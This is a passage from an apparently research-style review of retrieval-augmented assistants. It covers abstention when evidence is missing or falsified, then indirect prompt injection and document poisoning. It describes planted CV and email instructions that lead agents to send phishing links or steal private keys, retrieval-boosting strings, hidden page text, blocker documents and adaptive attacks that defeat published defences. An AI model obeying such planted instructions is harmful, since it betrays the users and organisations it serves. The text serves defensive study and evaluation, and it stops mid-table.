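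Partial evidence also makes models less likely to abstain, at least small ones. *CLADE* (2026) compares pages that have no information about a fact with pages that give only its general category. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.8% of questions when the page had no information and on 55.3% when it gave only the category. Abstention fell by 27 and 32 points in two other models of similar size. When the three models answered from a page that gave only the category, they were right only 45.5% to 59.4% of the time. A handbook that has a "family leave" heading but doesn't explain how the leave applies to adopters may therefore be a harder test than one without the heading.

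The conversation before the question can also change the result. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) varied how the conversation presented an earlier answer. When an earlier assistant turn had stated the answer confidently, Google's Gemma abstained 31.9 points less often than with no hint, on evidence classed as neutral. When the user insisted on the answer, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss abstained 41.3 points more often. Part of that increase may come from the scoring, because an insistent user asks the model to confirm something, and "I can't confirm that" counted as abstaining. A test that uses only single, polite questions won't show how a system responds when an employee writes "but yesterday you told me six weeks".

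Two tests from October 2026 cover this autumn's leading models, but neither involves retrieval. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, apparently without documents, and then replaced the right option with a wrong one. With the right option present, ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of questions and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol on 0.2%. Astra's rate rose by 11.1 points after the swap, but the average increase was only about 5 points, so a model's general readiness to abstain mattered far more than whether the right answer was available. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports more encouraging results from 18 data-analysis tasks with an option for insufficient data. Claude Opus 5.5 never chose that option when the data were intact, and chose it 59% of the time after the evidence was removed. In another 37% of those cases,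 it still gave the original answer despite the missing evidence.

### What an instruction to decline can do

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to decline. Foo and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on 331 questions about Singapore government policy on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving. A basic prompt told the model to cite its sources and to indicate when it found nothing relevant. With five retrieved pairs in the context, GPT-4o declined 40.2% of the questions. A stricter prompt, which told it to rely solely on the context and otherwise abstain, raised this to 60.7%. GPT-4o still answered about four in ten questions whose source fact was missing, and only a third of those answers were at least partly correct. Checking answers afterwards did not help much either. When Foo and colleagues had a version of Gemini with web search judge the mostly incorrect answers, it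 passed 59% of them as factual.

Setiawan got far better results from much smaller models, as long as the evidence was simply missing. His experiment puts the same question to a model with four different contexts of five passages each:

- In the supportive context, every passage is one that supports the answer, with repeats to fill the five places.
- In the degraded context, three places hold supporting passages and two hold distractors, which are passages the retriever ranked highly but which lack the answer.
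- In the missing context, all five are distractors.
- In the misleading context, one supporting passage names a wrong answer in place of the right one, and the other four are distractors.

A model should answer from the supportive and degraded contexts and abstain in the other two. In one example, the question is who sang a particular song. "Anne Archer" replaces "Tami Lynn" in the edited passage, which reads as smoothly as the original.

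Setiawan tested Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on two sets of 500 questions and compared five policies. The first three differ only in the prompt. The last two also have the model answer without any passages, and abstain if its confident answer from memory conflicts with the retrieved evidence. One of these compares the two answers as text, and the other uses a separate model to check each passage for a contradiction. The table shows the share of questions answered, averaged over the six combinations of model and question set.

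| Policy | Evidence missing | Evidence falsified | Evidence supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 6.2% | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Reason about the evidence, then decide | 0.0% | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Compare with an answer from memory | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Check passages against memory | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% |

An instruction to abstain if the context doesn't contain enough information almost eliminated answers when the evidence was missing. When the evidence was falsified, models given the same instruction still answered 41.6% of the questions, and Llama answered 74.3% on one question set. Most of those answers repeated the planted name. A falsified passage does contain enough information to answer, so the context is sufficient by Joren's definition even though it is wrong. Reasoning step by step about sufficiency hardly helps,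 because the model is still considering the same question and reaches the same conclusion.

The instruction also cut the share of questions that the models answered from supportive passages by 12.4 points. Slightly more than half of the newly declined questions were ones the models had been getting wrong, so declining them did no harm, but the models had been answering the rest correctly.

The results with missing evidence look too good compared with those of Foo and colleagues, and the reply format may explain part of the gap. Setiawan's models had to fill in a field with either "answer" or "abstain", even under the policy that never mentions abstaining. A similar restriction raised abstention in Moon's experiment. A product that lets the model write free text might do much worse than 0.3%.

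Setiawan's misleading condition is hard for a model because nothing in the context contradicts the edited passage, so only the model's own memory can expose it. Memory could conceivably do this for a song on Wikipedia, but not for a company's notice period, which the model never learned. If someone changes the handbook from four weeks to eight and the assistant says eight, it has done what the company asked, and the fault lies with whoever let the edit through. The two memory checks would also be of little use here, because they fall back on the plain instruction when the model has no confident answer of its own. This happened with Phi-4-mini on one question set, where it abstained on 95% of questions asked without passages.

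If the corpus also contained a genuine copy of the clause, the model could detect the conflict between the two versions. Setiawan didn't test that case, but LIT-RAGBench includes tasks with contradictory evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 identified the inconsistency in all of them, while many other models relied on a single source.

### Training, retrieval and their costs

*Twin Worlds* (2026) groups existing methods for improving abstention into fine-tuning, uncertainty estimation and agreement between several models. It argues that these methods mostly do not account for how the retrieved evidence affects what a model writes.

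The complaint in *Twin Worlds* is fair, because a model that can detect when its memory lacks an answer can still be misled by a passage on a related subject.

Muhamed and colleagues compared two versions of the open OLMo 2 models. One had learned by imitating example replies, and the other had also learned from pairs of better and worse replies, a method called direct preference optimisation. The additional training raised refusal accuracy at every model size, with the largest gain at 7 billion parameters, where accuracy more than tripled. It also improved ordinary answers at every size except that one. Even so, the largest OLMo model reached a refusal accuracy of only 19.3%. This was general-purpose training, and a developer who trained specifically on unanswerable questions might do better, or might get results like GPT-4o's.

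Extra reasoning has no consistent effect on refusals. Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning changed its refusal accuracy by less than a percentage point. In DeclineCraft, switching on thinking raised the share of answerable questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted from 78.7% to 96.0%, but lowered its correct refusals from 87.7% to 73.7%. An HR department might well accept fewer correct refusals in exchange for more attempts at answerable questions.

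Changes to retrieval can help by showing the model when a search has found nothing. Zeng, Deng and colleagues built LogicalRAG, in which the model writes searches with required words, alternatives and exclusions, and the system returns only passages that match. If nothing matches, the model sees an empty result instead of the nearest passages. In the removal experiment, refusals rose from 76.7% with a conventional mixed search to 82.8% with LogicalRAG, and wrong answers fell from 12.8% to 8.3%. They attribute the gain to the clearer signal from failed searches, which is plausible, though they didn't isolate it from the other differences between the two kinds of search.

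It is less clear how much accuracy LogicalRAG loses on answerable questions. Over a large Wikipedia corpus, the two systems answered 71.7% and 71.6% of these correctly. Over a smaller corpus, LogicalRAG answered 59.5% of one question set correctly, compared with 66.2% for the conventional search. The scores don't separate refusals from wrong answers, so either could account for the 6.7-point gap.

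Every model in the DeclineCraft table declined fewer unanswerable questions when it could search repeatedly. GPT-5 mini's rate fell from 70.3% to 52.7%, though it also attempted slightly more of the answerable questions and got more of them right. Foo and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave GPT-4o the entire collection instead of five retrieved pairs. Under the strict prompt, its refusals fell from 60.7% to 49.2%. More text on related subjects seems to give a model more material for a guess. This is a reason to have the HR assistant fetch a few well-matched passages, and to check on answerable questions that they still include the one an employee needs.

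## Experiments on instructions hidden in retrieved documents

When Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in 2023, they tested it on applications they had built themselves and on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. They reported demonstrations and qualitative observations. Later researchers have tried to measure how often such attacks succeed, and their figures run from 0% to 100%. Some of that spread comes from differences between models and attackers' goals, and some from how much of the attack each team tested.

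### Three events in one attack

An instruction in an applicant's CV does harm only if the retriever returns it, the model follows it and the resulting action gets through. The chance of all three events is

P(harm) = P(retrieved) × P(followed, if retrieved) × P(gets through, if followed)

Suppose the retriever returns the planted passage for 40% of the questions that HR officers ask about candidates. The model follows the instruction in 30% of the cases where it sees it, and the company's controls let half of the resulting actions through. Then

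0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06

Out of 1,000 questions, the passage reaches the model 400 times, the model follows the hidden instruction 120 times, and 60 actions succeed. A researcher who puts the passage directly into the context measures only how often the model follows the instruction once it has the passage. That rate is 0.3 (120 of 400), five times the 0.06 rate for the whole attack. The 0.3 figure is still useful for comparing models, and it is nearly right for a product where the user opens one particular email and asks for a summary, because the text is then certain to be in the context. It is a poor estimate for an assistant that searches 100,000 passages.

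Very different systems can have the same 6% rate. A second company's retriever might return the planted passage only 6% of the time, while its model follows every instruction it receives and no controls limit what the model does next. If the attacker finds a way to get the passage retrieved every time, the first company's rate rises to 15% and the second company's to 100%.

### False articles in a Wikipedia search

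In *Rag 'n Roll*, De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) ran one of the first tests of a whole pipeline. Their corpus held 119 Wikipedia pages that each answered one question, and 3,000 unrelated pages. For each question, they added an article that gave a false answer. They assumed an attacker who could add documents and guess what people would ask, but didn't know the exact wording of the questions or which retriever and model the system used. In the default set-up, the system fetched six passages and Llama 3 8B wrote the answer.

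With a clean corpus, the system answered 74.8% of the questions correctly. After De Stefano and colleagues added a plain false article, it gave only the false answer to 19.3% of the questions and both answers to another 18.5%. They then tried several published techniques for raising a document's rank. One of the most effective was to repeat the expected question in the article. With this technique, the system gave only the false answer to 38.7% of the questions and both answers to 19.3%.

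A higher rank therefore helped, but much less than earlier research on rankings alone might suggest. The system split the articles into passages, so text meant to raise the rank could end up in a different passage from the false claim and have no effect. The context often also contained the true article, and the model had to choose between it and the false one.

The attacks succeeded less often when there were more true articles. In a smaller test with 20 questions, six false articles succeeded about 60% of the time against one true article and about 45% against four. A notice period that appears in the handbook, the contract template and the intranet is harder to displace than one that appears only once. Changing the system's settings helped less. One re-ranker (a second model that re-sorts the retrieved passages) reduced the attacks' success, but it also halved the share of correct answers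 on the clean corpus. Even a set-up chosen for robustness, with GPT-4 and twelve passages, gave the false answer alone to 21.0% of the questions when the false article was plain, and to 42.9% when a language model had rewritten the article to rank well.

The models date from 2024, so the exact rates are mostly of historical interest. The planted articles also contained false statements rather than instructions, which affects the first of the three events, retrieval. An article that answers a question wrongly is still about that question, so the retriever tends to find it without help. The retriever is less likely to find an instruction to send a file somewhere, because it isn't about anything an employee would ask.

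### Getting an instruction retrieved

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a 2026 paper for the USENIX Security conference, Chang, Bao and colleagues planted instructions in 11 public corpora of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents and tested 100 questions from each. An instruction planted on its own never reached the top five retrieved passages in any corpus.

They then divided the planted text into a part that gets it retrieved and a part that carries the instruction. The first part is a short string, ten tokens long by default. A program finds it by trying many strings and keeping those that bring the text's vector closest to the vector of the expected question. The attacker has to know that question and be able to send text to the embedding model, but doesn't need to see the corpus or the inner workings of either model. With OpenAI's embedding model, the search cost about $0.21 per question.

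On seven of the corpora, strings of five to ten tokens put the planted text in the top five results almost every time. On the two hardest, the rate typically passed 80% with about 15 tokens. Chang and colleagues also tested eight embedding models on a set of financial questions. The planted text reached the top five for 90% to 100% of the questions, and newer and larger models were no safer.

The attack's success depended on how closely the genuine passages matched the question, while the size of the corpus made no visible difference. On one corpus, the fifth-best genuine passage had an average similarity score of 0.75 when the attack succeeded, and scores reached 0.82 when it failed. If this holds for an HR corpus, the most vulnerable questions are those that the documents barely cover. For example, if the documents said little about adoption leave, a planted passage on the subject would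 have few close matches to outrank, and the model would have no genuine answer to compare it with. Gap questions written to test refusal would therefore be useful for testing this attack too.

The attack may fail when a string made for one embedding model is used against another. Strings made with a small Qwen model got the planted text retrieved only 10% of the time when the target used OpenAI's model. Chang and colleagues tested only vector search, without the keyword matching or re-ranking that many products add. De Stefano and colleagues found that those additions did little against false articles, but those articles were not built by searching for strings like these.

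The 0% result for a bare instruction also offers little reassurance to an HR department, because an applicant's instruction sits inside a CV, which is relevant to the department's questions. If an officer asks which candidates have payroll experience, the system may retrieve the instruction along with the applicant's real job history, unless it has split the two into separate passages.

### From the context to an action

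Chang and colleagues next measured the whole attack. Their simplest test tried to make the model give one fixed answer to every question. They describe the success rates as often close to 100%, but the 132 rates they print, one for each combination of open model and corpus, range from 10% to 100% and average about 65%. Failed retrieval explains only part of the shortfall. On two of the corpora where retrieval was nearly perfect, the average success rates were about 93% and 48%, so how often the models followed the instruction varied a good deal with the kind of question.

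They then gave an assistant access to a mailbox from the Enron email collection and let it search the mail, send messages, look up contacts and run code. They wrote ten ordinary questions about the mailbox and planted one email for each question. The table compares the full attack with a simpler one that places an instruction directly in the context. In the full attack, the assistant has to find the planted email by searching, and the email also contains the expected question and a string to raise its rank.

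| Attacker's goal | GPT-4o, in context | GPT-4o, full attack | GPT-4o mini, in context | GPT-4o mini, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer | 4% | 16% | 0% | 4% |
| Email with a phishing link | 77% | 84% | 87% | 74% |
| Phishing link to every contact | 100% | 98% | 44% | 84% |
| Theft of a private key, one agent | 2% | 2% | 4% | 22% |
| Theft of a private key, several agents | 58% | 80% | 54% | 36% |

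The full attack has the higher rate in six of the ten comparisons. With only ten questions and five repeats, some of those differences may be noise, but a rise from 44% to 84% probably isn't. The search can't explain a rise, because it can only lower the rate or leave it unchanged. The extra text must also have changed how the model treated the instruction. Perhaps an email that opens on the user's own subject looks more like something the model should act on.

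This makes it unsafe to multiply a retrieval rate from one study by an obedience rate from another. The obedience rate has to come from passages that are actually retrieved. Chang and colleagues conclude that tests with the text already in context can give results that are too high or too low, and their data support this.

The last two rows compare a single agent with a team of agents that divide the work. GPT-4o almost never stole the key when it worked alone, but the theft succeeded 80% of the time when a team shared the task. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because the agent running the code sees only a teammate's request, not the suspicious email or the user's question. That would make it a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler.

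Almost nothing in these experiments prevented the third event, since the agents could send mail and run code without anyone's approval. Attacks would succeed less often at a company that made the HR officer confirm each outgoing message, though how much less often depends on how carefully she reads. The risk extends to real products, such as the one in which the EchoLeak flaw was reported, where the attack also began with a planted email.

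### Hidden text on web pages

Software that prepares documents for the index may extract instructions that a reader can't see. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, studied this with 6,200 pages written in the style of social media posts. They placed instructions in five parts of a page that often survive text extraction. They tested keyword and vector search with open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and the system retrieved five passages by default. Their prompt told the model not to follow any instructions in the context.

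They also tested three mitigations. The first strips hidden elements and risky attributes from the page's markup. The second removes invisible and look-alike characters. The third makes the model cite a retrieved passage for every sentence it writes. The table gives the share of questions for which the model followed the planted instruction.

| Location of the instruction | No mitigation | Markup cleaned | Characters cleaned | All three |
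|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden element | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image description | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Label for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Each kind of cleaning worked only on the kinds of hidden text it was built for. Markup cleaning had no effect on invisible characters, and neither kind had much effect on labels for screen readers. A company that tested its filter with only one kind of hidden text could easily think the filter worked on all of them.

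Cleaning both markup and characters reduced the share of questions the system could answer by only about two percentage points, and markup cleaning added only about 3% to the response time. About half of the attacks that still succeeded used instructions in the visible body of the page. Cleaning can't remove those without also removing legitimate sentences, such as a handbook's request to send a form to payroll. The citation rule worked best against these visible instructions, reducing their success by 78%.

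Guo and Wei repeated the test on 2,350 pages they collected from real blogs, documentation sites and forums. The attack success rate was 22.7% without mitigations and 4.3% with all three. A second set of instructions, which they call adaptive, raised those figures to 28.9% and 5.4%. They left testing against attackers who know the system's full prompt to future work, so the rate with all three mitigations could be higher than 5.4%.

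The rates combine retrieval and obedience, with no separate figure for either, and don't cover the third event. A software detector decided whether the model had obeyed. In a sample checked by people, it caught 89% of the true cases, and 92% of the cases it flagged were correct. The counts printed for that check add up to 1,400 responses, although the paper gives the total as 1,200. The corpus included about 200 PDF and image files, but the results don't show them separately, which makes them less useful to an HR department because most CVs arrive as PDFs.

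### Why a planted falsehood needs a different defence

PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues, is the best-known attack that plants false information. The attacker writes passages that the retriever will return for a chosen question and that lead the model to a chosen wrong answer, according to *PIDP-Attack* by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026). Chang and colleagues report a success rate of 58% with a single document and Llama 2 7B. Wang and colleagues report an average of 92% in their own tests, which allow a small number of planted passages. Their new attack averages 98%, but it also requires the attacker to alter the user's question before it reaches the system. Someone who can only submit a document, such as a job applicant, could not do that, so the three rates don't show which attack is more dangerous.

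Suppose someone wants the HR assistant to tell staff that the notice period is eight weeks when it is four. They could plant a document that states the false figure, or one containing an instruction to give it. Staff would see the same wrong answer either way, but the two documents get past different defences.

A screening tool that looks for commands won't flag the false statement, because it contains none. Markup cleaning won't remove it, because it is visible text. Training the model to treat passages as data doesn't help either, since the false figure is data and the model is supposed to answer from the passages. Restrictions on tools and links limit what a model can do if it follows a hidden instruction, but they don't stop it from giving the wrong notice period.

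Checking sources against each other works better against false facts than against hidden instructions. If four documents give a period of four weeks and one gives eight, a careful model can detect the conflict. A hidden instruction may contain no factual claim to compare with the other documents, and it can tell the model to ignore them. Voting across passages avoids this problem, but only for short answers.

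The number of retrieved passages may also change how well false documents and hidden instructions work, in different ways. De Stefano and colleagues found that fetching more passages reduced the share of false answers, because the true article was more likely to be among them. When Guo and Wei raised the number from three to ten, attacks hidden in page markup succeeded slightly more often. A hidden instruction may work just by being in the context, whether or not the true article is there too. An HR department that fetches more passages to counter false documents could therefore make hidden instructions slightly more effective.

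### Documents that stop the system from answering

An attacker may want the assistant to say nothing useful. For example, a manager who doesn't want his team to learn how to file a grievance might save a document that keeps the assistant from explaining the procedure. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) calls such a text a blocker document and shows that one is enough to make a system refuse to answer a particular question. One of its methods for writing these documents requires only sending the system questions and reading the replies. However, the documents it produces are easy to detect, and each blocks only one question and its rewordings. The paper leaves open whether one document could block a whole class of questions.

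Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, studied planted documents that make a model give a fluent answer with no useful content instead of refusing. The documents suggest that sources disagree or that the matter is unsettled, and a cautious model responds by hedging. An employee who asks about the grievance procedure might get a polite paragraph saying that procedures vary and that several factors may apply. This is harder to notice than a sudden refusal, which someone may report, because the employee would probably blame the handbook for the vague answer.

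Zhang and colleagues selected 100 questions from each of three public sets, all of which their system answered properly with a clean corpus. For each question, they planted one document and used the system's replies to improve it by trial and error. In the retrieval tests they report in detail, the planted document reached the top five at least 94% of the time. They also adapted three earlier kinds of attack to the same goal. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

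| Attack | Empty answer | Refusal | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 16.2% | 78.6% | 94.9% |
| Blocker document | 26.7% | 38.0% | 64.7% |
| PoisonedRAG | 29.1% | 38.9% | 68.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 79.9% | 13.7% | 93.6% |

On this question set, the new method caused no more useful answers to be lost in total than an ordinary planted instruction did. However, a monitor that counted refusals would have caught most of the failures from the planted instruction and only about one in seven from the new method. On the other two question sets, the new method also caused more answers to be lost in total than any other method.

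A language model scored how useful each answer was. Zhang and colleagues used that score both to improve their documents and to count their successes, which could make their method look more effective than it is. They report that a check by four graduate students and tests with other scoring models supported the scores. Most of their results come from Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which date from 2023, but they also report that the documents worked on newer commercial models in smaller tests.

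Fetching more passages didn't help. On one question set, the rate for Mistral 7B rose from 85.6% with four passages to 92.2% with ten. Rewording the question made little difference, and one document often affected three to five related questions. Filters for harmful output are also unlikely to catch the attack, because a vague answer about grievances contains nothing harmful. In this kind of attack, the third event follows almost automatically from the second.

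Making an assistant more careful about missing or conflicting evidence can also make it more vulnerable to these attacks. RefusalBench counts a refusal as correct when two passages clearly contradict, and an attacker can create that contradiction by adding one document. The caution that helps a system pass a refusal test could therefore also let an insider stop it from answering. To find this weakness, a tester has to ask questions that the handbook answers, with and without the planted document, and count how many useful answers are lost.

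## Defences against hidden instructions under repeated and adaptive attack

Guo and Wei cut the success rate of hidden instructions to 4.7% with all their mitigations combined, but they left attackers who know the system's full prompt to future work. An applicant can find out which product a company uses, read about its defences and apply again next month with a different CV. The HR department therefore needs to know how well a defence works against someone who has studied it and can try more than once.

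### Four kinds of defence and their costs

The easiest defence is to mark retrieved text as data. In spotlighting, the application puts markers around or throughout the retrieved text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that replaces the spaces between words in emails with a short random string and wraps the emails in delimiters with a random ending, so an outsider can't easily forge the end of the marked section. The markers can confuse a weak model, though. Phi-3, a small open model, almost never obeyed a planted email when the marked input was long, but Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that it couldn't process the formatting at all. A simpler variant, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the documents.

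Some defences train the model itself to resist hidden instructions. To teach an instruction hierarchy, a developer trains the model on conflicts between sources until it favours the operator's instructions over text from less trusted sources. Meta SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation to make the model prefer replies that ignore the planted instruction. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google trained Gemini 2.5. The researchers wrote realistic conversations in which the model used tools such as email, then ran automated attacks to find planted texts that worked in those conversations. They then generated safe replies, in which the model did only what the user had asked, and trained it on them. Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models on a public leaderboard, so the training doesn't seem to have reduced its general ability much.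 However, a company that rents its model can't train it this way and depends on the developer to do so.

A classifier checks the retrieved passages before the main model processes them and blocks any that look like an attack. Its main drawback is false alarms, because office documents are full of ordinary instructions. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained a small model to judge the passages together with the user's question. On 659 test items, it caught 99.4% of the attacks and flagged 2.6% of the harmless items. Meta's Prompt-Guard, which was given only the passages, caught 90.0% and flagged 69.0%. The comparison favours Rai's model, because the same language model generated both its training items and the test items. Rai doesn't claim that the model would withstand an adaptive attacker. The model also added 293 to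 404 milliseconds to each request, well above Rai's target of 100.

In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) combined a check on the user's input, a ranking of sources and a check on the finished answer. On 5,080 samples, which included attacks typed by users, the combination cut the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3% and added about 61 milliseconds of delay. It also flagged 4.8% of harmless samples. If the HR assistant handled 1,000 requests and five of them retrieved an attack, a filter with that false-alarm rate would stop about 48 harmless requests. Even if it also caught all five attacks, about nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

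The fourth approach allows for the possibility that the model may follow a hidden instruction, and limits what it can do as a result. CaMeL, for example, fixes its plan before it reads any documents. If an HR officer asks for a comparison of candidates and an email to the hiring manager, the plan is to search the CVs, summarise them and write to the manager. A hidden instruction in a CV can't add a search of personnel files, because the plan is already fixed. But if the officer wants to email each applicant at the address on their CV, the plan uses a value from an untrusted document, so the company also needs rules about which information may go to which address.

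Such designs remove some of the assistant's abilities. The officer couldn't ask it to follow an onboarding checklist, because the application can't plan the steps before it has read the checklist. Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date.

### Results when the attacker adapts

Researchers often test a defence by replaying a fixed collection of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapted to each one. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed candidate texts, scored how close each came to the attacker's goal, and used the best ones to propose more. They also held a contest with more than 500 people. They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much an attacker would need.

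The table compares results under fixed and adaptive attacks. The first three rows come from Nasr and colleagues, and the last comes from Google's tests of Gemini 2.5.

| Defence | Kind | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeating the request | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
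| Gemini 2.5 | Training | 18% | up to 94.6% |

Classifiers did little better. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences and warn against comparing the rates, so PIGuard's lower rate doesn't make it the best choice. People were more effective than the automated search, which succeeded in 69% of a selected subset of scenarios. Between them, the human contestants succeeded in all of those scenarios.

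These rates are close to a worst case. When the search program attacked a classifier, it received the classifier's confidence score after each try, which a job applicant would never see. The study shows that a determined attacker can get past these defences, but it doesn't estimate how many applicants would manage it. None of the 12 defences it tested fixes the application's actions in advance, as designs like CaMeL do.

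Google's researchers tested planted emails and calendar events designed to make Gemini send out private data, such as a passport number, from the user's conversation. They assumed the model would always retrieve the planted text. Each text had to work across conversations the attacker hadn't seen. Against an undefended Gemini 2.0, at least one of three automated methods succeeded more than 70% of the time in every setting, and a highly successful text cost less than $10 to produce.

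The researchers then added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time. In 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and attack method, the adaptive attack did at least as well as one developed without the defence. In the other eight it did worse, possibly because the defence gave the search program misleading feedback without making the model safer. A tester should therefore also try attacks developed against the undefended system.

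The results for Gemini 2.5 show how a fixed test can mislead a developer. Attacks made for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model but 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks. With new attacks made for each model, the average success rate across three methods and two scenarios fell only from about 89% to 42%. The most effective method still succeeded against Gemini 2.5 53.6% of the time through email and 94.6% through the calendar. Google's training had covered the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the protection may not have carried over well to an unfamiliar tool.

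Following the retrieved text with a plain warning not to disclose private information lowered the 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had held Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%, so training and the warning worked better together than either did alone. But the warning interferes with legitimate requests. For example, an HR assistant that has to send salary details to payroll couldn't use it unchanged.

### Contests with hundreds of attackers

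Microsoft and its partners ran the contest behind *LLMail-Inject* in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. The 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, each an email to a simulated assistant's mailbox. To succeed, the email had to reach the model, get past the defences and make the assistant send a particular message. Participants knew how the defences worked and learned which of these steps each email had completed, but they couldn't see the assistant's replies.

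In the first phase, about 3,000 of some 371,000 submissions (0.8%) succeeded. Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted how many teams eventually succeeded, and that result looks very different. The table covers the level where the assistant searched the mailbox and the attacker had to extract a profit forecast from another email. The success rates are for GPT-4o mini.

| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded | Average attempts before first success |
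|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 55 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | not reported |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 165 |
| Language model as judge | 31.8% | 535 |
| All combined | 16.6% | not reported |

TaskTracker looks for changes in a model's internal activity after it reads the outside text. The judge is a language model prompted to look for injections. In a later check, the judge caught 99.4% of the first-phase emails that had triggered the tool, while two versions of Microsoft's text classifier caught 60% and 68%. The judge costs much more to run.

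Evading a detector also made attacks weaker. Among first-phase submissions that reached the model, about 19% of those detected made it call the email tool, compared with 4% of those undetected. This helps explain why combining defences worked so well. In the second phase, the organisers strengthened several defences at once, and nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o mini.

The collected attacks also worked without adjustment on models that hadn't been part of the contest. They succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini, 32% on Meta SecAlign and about 23% on GPT-5 with high reasoning. Attacks in earlier benchmarks had succeeded less than 5% of the time on SecAlign, so even a fixed collection of attacks can be a hard test if people wrote them while adapting to real defences.

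In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a contest run by the security firm Gray Swan with AI developers and government institutes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. For most scenarios, a success required a harmful action and a final reply that gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still succeeded against Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

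Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn, since participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. However, the rates include every participant's failed experiments, so a skilled attacker with a tested text would succeed more often than average. For all 13 models, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants hadn't run out of working attacks when the contest ended. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the contest regularly, with rounds up to August 2026.

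### Developers' figures for 2026

Many of the published figures come from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it issues with new models. VentureBeat reported results from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, and its article *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives those for Opus 4.8, released in May. Anthropic published every figure in this table, and all of them are for its own models.

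| Model and setting | Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | not needed |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | not reported |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, web browser | rate per attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |

The attack success rate for the same model can range from 0% to 78.6% depending on the setting, so a company needs figures from a setting like its own. Safeguards made a much bigger difference for Opus 4.8 in the browser than for Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, but the two tests differ too much to show why.

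Anthropic released Opus 5 in July. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that attackers succeeded against it 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts on a test from Gray Swan. The rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%.

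Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. It also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some cases. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reported only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. The results for SecAlign and Gemini 2.5 show how little a fixed-attack test like this can reveal about new attacks.

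### The effect of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and one attempt's result has no bearing on the next, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.37, or 63%. This is the figure that supported Willison's argument against settling for a 99% defence. To keep that chance below 1%, the company would need a defence that fails about once in 10,000 attempts.

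Real attempts usually aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for Opus 4.5 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on another Gray Swan test. The table compares such results with what the formula predicts from the rate for one attempt.

| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted | Observed |
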